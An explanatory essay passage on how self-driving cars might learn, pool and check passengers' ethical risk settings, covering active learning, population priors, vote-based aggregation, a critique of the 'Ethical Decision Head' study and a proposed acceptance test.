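Active learning uses early answers to choose later questions, so if a passenger changes their mind, the software keeps asking about the wrong part of the scale. This is a realistic danger because many passengers will form their view during the first few questions. Keswani and colleagues suggest ignoring some of the first answers or giving recent ones more weight.

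Active learning otherwise suits a single passenger weight, since the software has only one number to find. But passengers may also be thinking about fault, the number of people or the law. The model then leaves out considerations that affect their answers, which is the kind of error that caused trouble in the simulations. Passengers may also overlook details, for example by picturing the stone wall and skipping the injury figures. The method in *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a paper about robots, allows for this by removing the ignored feature's influence on the predicted answer.

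Another problem is that people cannot always choose, as Flanigan and Si (2026) point out in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*. Somebody who wants both to save the most lives and to protect their family has no settled answer if a trolley must hit either their mother or 1,000 strangers. If they are forced to pick, they may answer arbitrarily, and the software will treat that answer as a preference. In simulations, letting people report indecision considerably reduced the number of questions needed, partly because indecision can show that the two options are close.

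A passenger form should include "I can't decide" as an answer and then ask why the passenger chose it. A passenger who finds the two options equally bad is near the switching point, but one who is torn between two strong principles may not be.

Passengers can't express some priorities by answering questions about single cases. Flanigan and Si give the example of wanting a rule that doesn't harm one group disproportionately. A passenger might accept a little extra risk to a cyclist in one pass but object if cyclists bore most of the risk over a year. The form should therefore include a separate question about this.

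Two other recent systems suggest ways to shorten the questioning. *VISTA* (2026) selects the questions that should best predict a person's answers to a target set, and varies the number of questions from person to person. For a car, the target set should cover the manoeuvres that the available settings would change. *GUIDE* (2026) uses a language model to turn free-text remarks into evidence, which it combines with the yes-or-no answers in one estimate. It collects conditional preferences separately as rules, which would suit a parent who wants a different setting for trips with children. Scoring remarks is riskier here, because the language model's biases could affect the estimate without the passenger noticing.

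An ethics setting probably needs only a modest form of active learning. The company could write and test a bank of questions in advance, ask everyone the same first few, and let the software choose one or two follow-ups from the bank.

### Starting from other people's answers

The calculations so far started by treating every candidate weight as equally likely. The model in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) draws on other people's answers instead. It assumes that the members of a group, such as a country, have weights scattered around a group average, and it estimates the average and the spread along with each person's own weights. It also estimates which weights tend to go together, so an answer about one thing can improve the estimate of another.

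They tested the model on Moral Machine data, using eight of each person's answers to predict the next five. Its predictions improved as the group grew from 4 people to 128. It also predicted better than a model that treated every person separately and models that gave everyone the same weights. Eight answers are not many for a problem with 18 features, so information about the group helped the model predict each person's answers.

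The same feature can work against a passenger with unusual views. Suppose half of a company's earlier customers preferred 0.5, 30% preferred 0.35 and 20% preferred 0.2. If the software starts from these shares, the parent's two answers make 0.5 the most likely setting, at 45%, with 0.35 at 39%. The software would choose 0.5 because more of the earlier customers preferred it, even though the parent's answers fit 0.35 better.

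This may be the best guess statistically. Out of 100 customers, about 15 would want 0.5 but give these two answers by mistake, while about 13 would want 0.35 and give them. But starting from other people's answers is hard to justify to the parent, who was told that the choice was theirs. It could also give two people different settings for identical answers because they live in different countries. A fair compromise would be to use earlier customers' answers to choose informative questions, but estimate the final setting only from the passenger's own answers.

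Kim and colleagues also found that people took longer to answer dilemmas that were close calls under their model, and they suggest using response times to learn people's preferences faster. Response times are less useful on a phone, where a slow answer may only mean that the person was distracted.

### The Ethical Decision Head

In *The Ethical Decision Head* (August 2026), Mbrice, Ali and colleagues tried to teach a simulated car ethics from human judgments. They describe a component that takes over when braking can't prevent a collision and either stays on course, swerves left or swerves right. They wrote 200 scenarios and used 160 for training and 40 for testing.

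Two raters from a college population who had not studied ethical theory picked the more ethical outcome from each pair they saw. A Bradley–Terry model learned to score actions from these choices. A neural network then learned to choose actions by trial and error, with 70% of its reward based on these scores and 30% on fixed safety rules.

The network's choices matched a rule of minimising casualties in only 42.5% of the test scenarios. When the researchers replaced the human feedback with a reward they had designed, the network's accuracy peaked at 90.3%. They conclude that the raters rewarded self-sacrifice over saving the most people, and that the network learned this preference.

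The test used too few scenarios to support strong conclusions. A score of 42.5% means 17 correct out of 40, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 29% to 58%. Swerving left was the correct action in half of the 200 scenarios, so a program that always swerved left would have scored about 50%. The trained network never swerved left. A score of 90.3% isn't possible on 40 scenarios (36 correct would be 90% and 37 would be 92.5%), so the two results may not come from the same test.

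The explanation is also doubtful. The researchers define the correct action as the one that harms the fewest pedestrians and don't count passengers, so a car that sacrificed its passenger to spare pedestrians would score well. A taste for heroism also doesn't explain why the network would swerve right but never left, unless the scenarios put the heroic option on the right. The researchers don't report how often the raters chose self-sacrifice. In one caption, Mbrice and colleagues give a different explanation, that the scoring model overfitted to noise in the raters' preferences.

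Both explanations could be partly true. To separate them, the researchers could count the raters' choices directly and check whether the scoring model predicts comparisons it was not fitted to. If the raters often chose self-sacrifice and the model predicted this, that would support the first explanation. The finding would still concern only two people, as the researchers stress. It would also describe what people admire from outside the car, which surveys suggest may differ from what they want as passengers.

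The study is still a useful warning for passenger settings. One passenger provides even less data than two raters, so a model with a single weight and perhaps a ceiling is much safer than a neural network with 45 inputs. The study also measured success against a moral theory, which is the wrong standard for a passenger's setting. If a passenger wants to accept extra risk for strangers, a car that departs from minimising casualties for that reason is doing what they asked. The software should instead compare its predictions with the passenger's own answers.

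### Pooling answers for shared cars and defaults

A car sometimes needs one setting for several people. Friends may share a robotaxi, and a company or government has to choose a default for passengers who never answer. The best-known way to combine views comes from Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*. It has four steps:

1. Ask many people to compare pairs of outcomes.
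2. Estimate a set of weights for each person.
3. Average everybody's weights into one set.
4. In a dilemma, pick the available option that scores best with the average weights.

The last step resembles a vote. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that, in their model of preferences, the same option is a winner under most common voting rules. The car would use the method only if it couldn't avoid the dilemma and the law didn't already determine what to do.

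They applied it to about 18.3 million Moral Machine answers from 1.3 million people. In cases with two options, the average weights gave the same winner as a vote among the individual models 98.2% of the time. Averaging therefore rarely changed the result, but this doesn't show that the individual models were right. In simulations with 20 voters and ten features, the estimated weights gave the correct winner 84.3% of the time when each person had made 30 comparisons, and 92.4% with 100. Moral Machine visitors averaged only about 14 comparisons each.

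Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, object that averaging can override minorities. They consider a population of two groups whose members agree among themselves, and look at the cases on which the groups disagree. By their formula, the minority gets its way in a smaller share of these cases when the groups disagree more often. A minority of 30% gets its way in about 26% of them if the groups disagree about half of all cases, but in only about 13% if they disagree about five cases in six.

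This shortfall comes from averaging several weights at once, and may not arise when only one weight is averaged. Suppose 70 customers want a passenger weight of 0.5 and 30 want 0.2. The average is 0.41. If the switching points of disputed cases are spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.5, the car does what the minority wants in 30% of those cases, which matches the minority's share of customers.

But people can also exaggerate. If the 30 customers answer 0 to pull the average down, the other 70 can answer 0.71 and bring it back to about 0.5. Feffer and colleagues prove a similar result for their two groups. When people answer strategically, there may be no stable outcome, but if there is one, it is the one the majority wants.

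Using the median, or middle answer, instead removes the reason to exaggerate, but in this example it gives 0.5 and ignores the 30 customers completely. Following one randomly chosen person gives the minority a chance of being chosen that matches its share of the group, and it gives people no reason to lie. But a company would find it hard to explain to an injured passenger that the car was following the preference of a stranger picked at random that morning.

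Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019) raise the more basic objection in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* that facts about what people prefer cannot by themselves show how a car ought to behave. If a culture valued a minority's lives less, programming its cars to follow an accurate average of people's preferences would build in that prejudice. The designer could prevent this by leaving ethnicity out of the questions, but that would be an ethical choice that did not come from the data.

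A poll can't justify a setting on its own. A government could still defend a vote as a fair procedure for settling a question on which reasonable people disagree, but everyone affected would need a say. A poll of robotaxi customers would leave out many of the pedestrians and cyclists who bear the consequences.

This is a reason to set the default at 0.5, whatever customers say. A lower default would expose passengers to extra risk they never agreed to, and a higher one would do the same to people outside the car.

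When friends share a car, it should use the highest setting among its adult passengers, up to a maximum of 0.5, so they don't need to vote. Suppose two of them have chosen 0.2 and the third 0.5. Using the average, 0.3, would make the third accept up to 2.3 units of risk to spare someone outside the car one unit. Using 0.5 means the other two lose the chance to give up some protection on this trip, but nobody has to make a sacrifice they did not choose.

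### An acceptance test

Before a personal setting takes effect, the company should check that it predicts what the passenger wants, lasts for more than one day and changes the car's driving as intended. Until then, the car should use the default.

*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) discusses how researchers use dilemmas as benchmarks for whether a system behaves ethically, and the problem of knowing which decision is moral. An acceptance test for a personal setting avoids this problem because it checks whether the car follows the passenger's choice. The law determines whether the car may follow it.

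The software should hold back some questions when it estimates the setting, then use them to check it. The most useful are those where the proposed setting and the default would make the car act differently, because answers to the others can't distinguish between the two. For example, the passenger might answer ten such questions, each about a different traffic situation, and pass if at least six answers fit the proposed setting.

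| Proposed setting | Passes if it is right | Passes if the passenger's true weight is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 97% | Under 1% |
| 0.35 | 75% | 9% |

These figures assume *k* = 2 and questions placed midway between the two settings. A quarter of the people who really want 0.35 would fail, another sign that this setting is hard to confirm. More questions would help but make the test longer.

The passenger should answer the main questions again about a month later. The software should compare the two estimated settings rather than the individual answers, because small changes in the answers are normal. If people depart from their usual answer 15% of the time, about two thirds of them will do so at least once in seven yes-or-no questions.

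Larger changes deserve attention. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), the kidney study in which models of the same person diverged over time, found prediction errors 5% to 16% higher for people whose answers and models were both unstable than for stable people. Some participants had simplified their reasoning over time, while others seemed to vary at random.

The study covered only about two weeks, so it can't show how much a passenger's views might change in a year. It does show why the software should ask for a reason when the setting changes. A passenger who has reconsidered after seeing a cycling accident should get the new setting, and one who was tired when first asked should not be held to those answers.

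The company should also show the passenger what the setting does. It could simulate the same overtaking manoeuvre, left turn and merge with the proposed setting and the default, label the two versions A and B, and ask which the passenger prefers. This can catch errors that a questionnaire would miss, such as a conversion that lowers the weight on collision risk when the passenger only wanted more protection for cyclists.

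Each replay needs a caption giving the expected injuries to the passenger and to other people. Viewers can't see a risk of a few in 10 million, and Gros and colleagues found that they often mistake animated everyday scenes for critical ones. The company should select manoeuvres that differ between the two settings. If it has trouble finding any, the setting has little practical effect, and the company should tell the passenger so.

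**Legal bounds.** Separate software should keep the car within the legal limits, whatever the estimate is. Engineers can test this by entering extreme answers, such as those of an imaginary passenger who refuses every swerve. The estimate will then be close to 1, but in the EU the car must still behave as if it were 0.5. Engineers should check the car's manoeuvres as well as the stored number, because other parts of the planner, such as a deduction for careless pedestrians, can favour the passenger even when the stored weight is 0.5.

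Mistakes in the two directions are not equally serious. If a passenger who wants 0.2 gets 0.5, the car still treats everyone equally. If a passenger who wants 0.5 gets 0.2, they may face up to four times as much risk as the car spares somebody else, without having agreed to it. The evidence for leaving the default should therefore be stronger than the evidence for keeping it. The car should stay at 0.5 if any of the following happens:

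- Fewer than six of the ten unseen answers fit the proposed setting.
- The second round of questions points to a different setting, and the passenger doesn't choose between the two after seeing both.
- The passenger prefers the default in the replays, or can't tell the difference even with the injury figures.
- The passenger leaves most questions undecided or asks the software to choose.

If a passenger fails a check, the software should show them which one and let them try again another day. If they pass but later stop responding to requests to repeat the questions, the car should return to the default after a period the company announced when the passenger first confirmed the setting.
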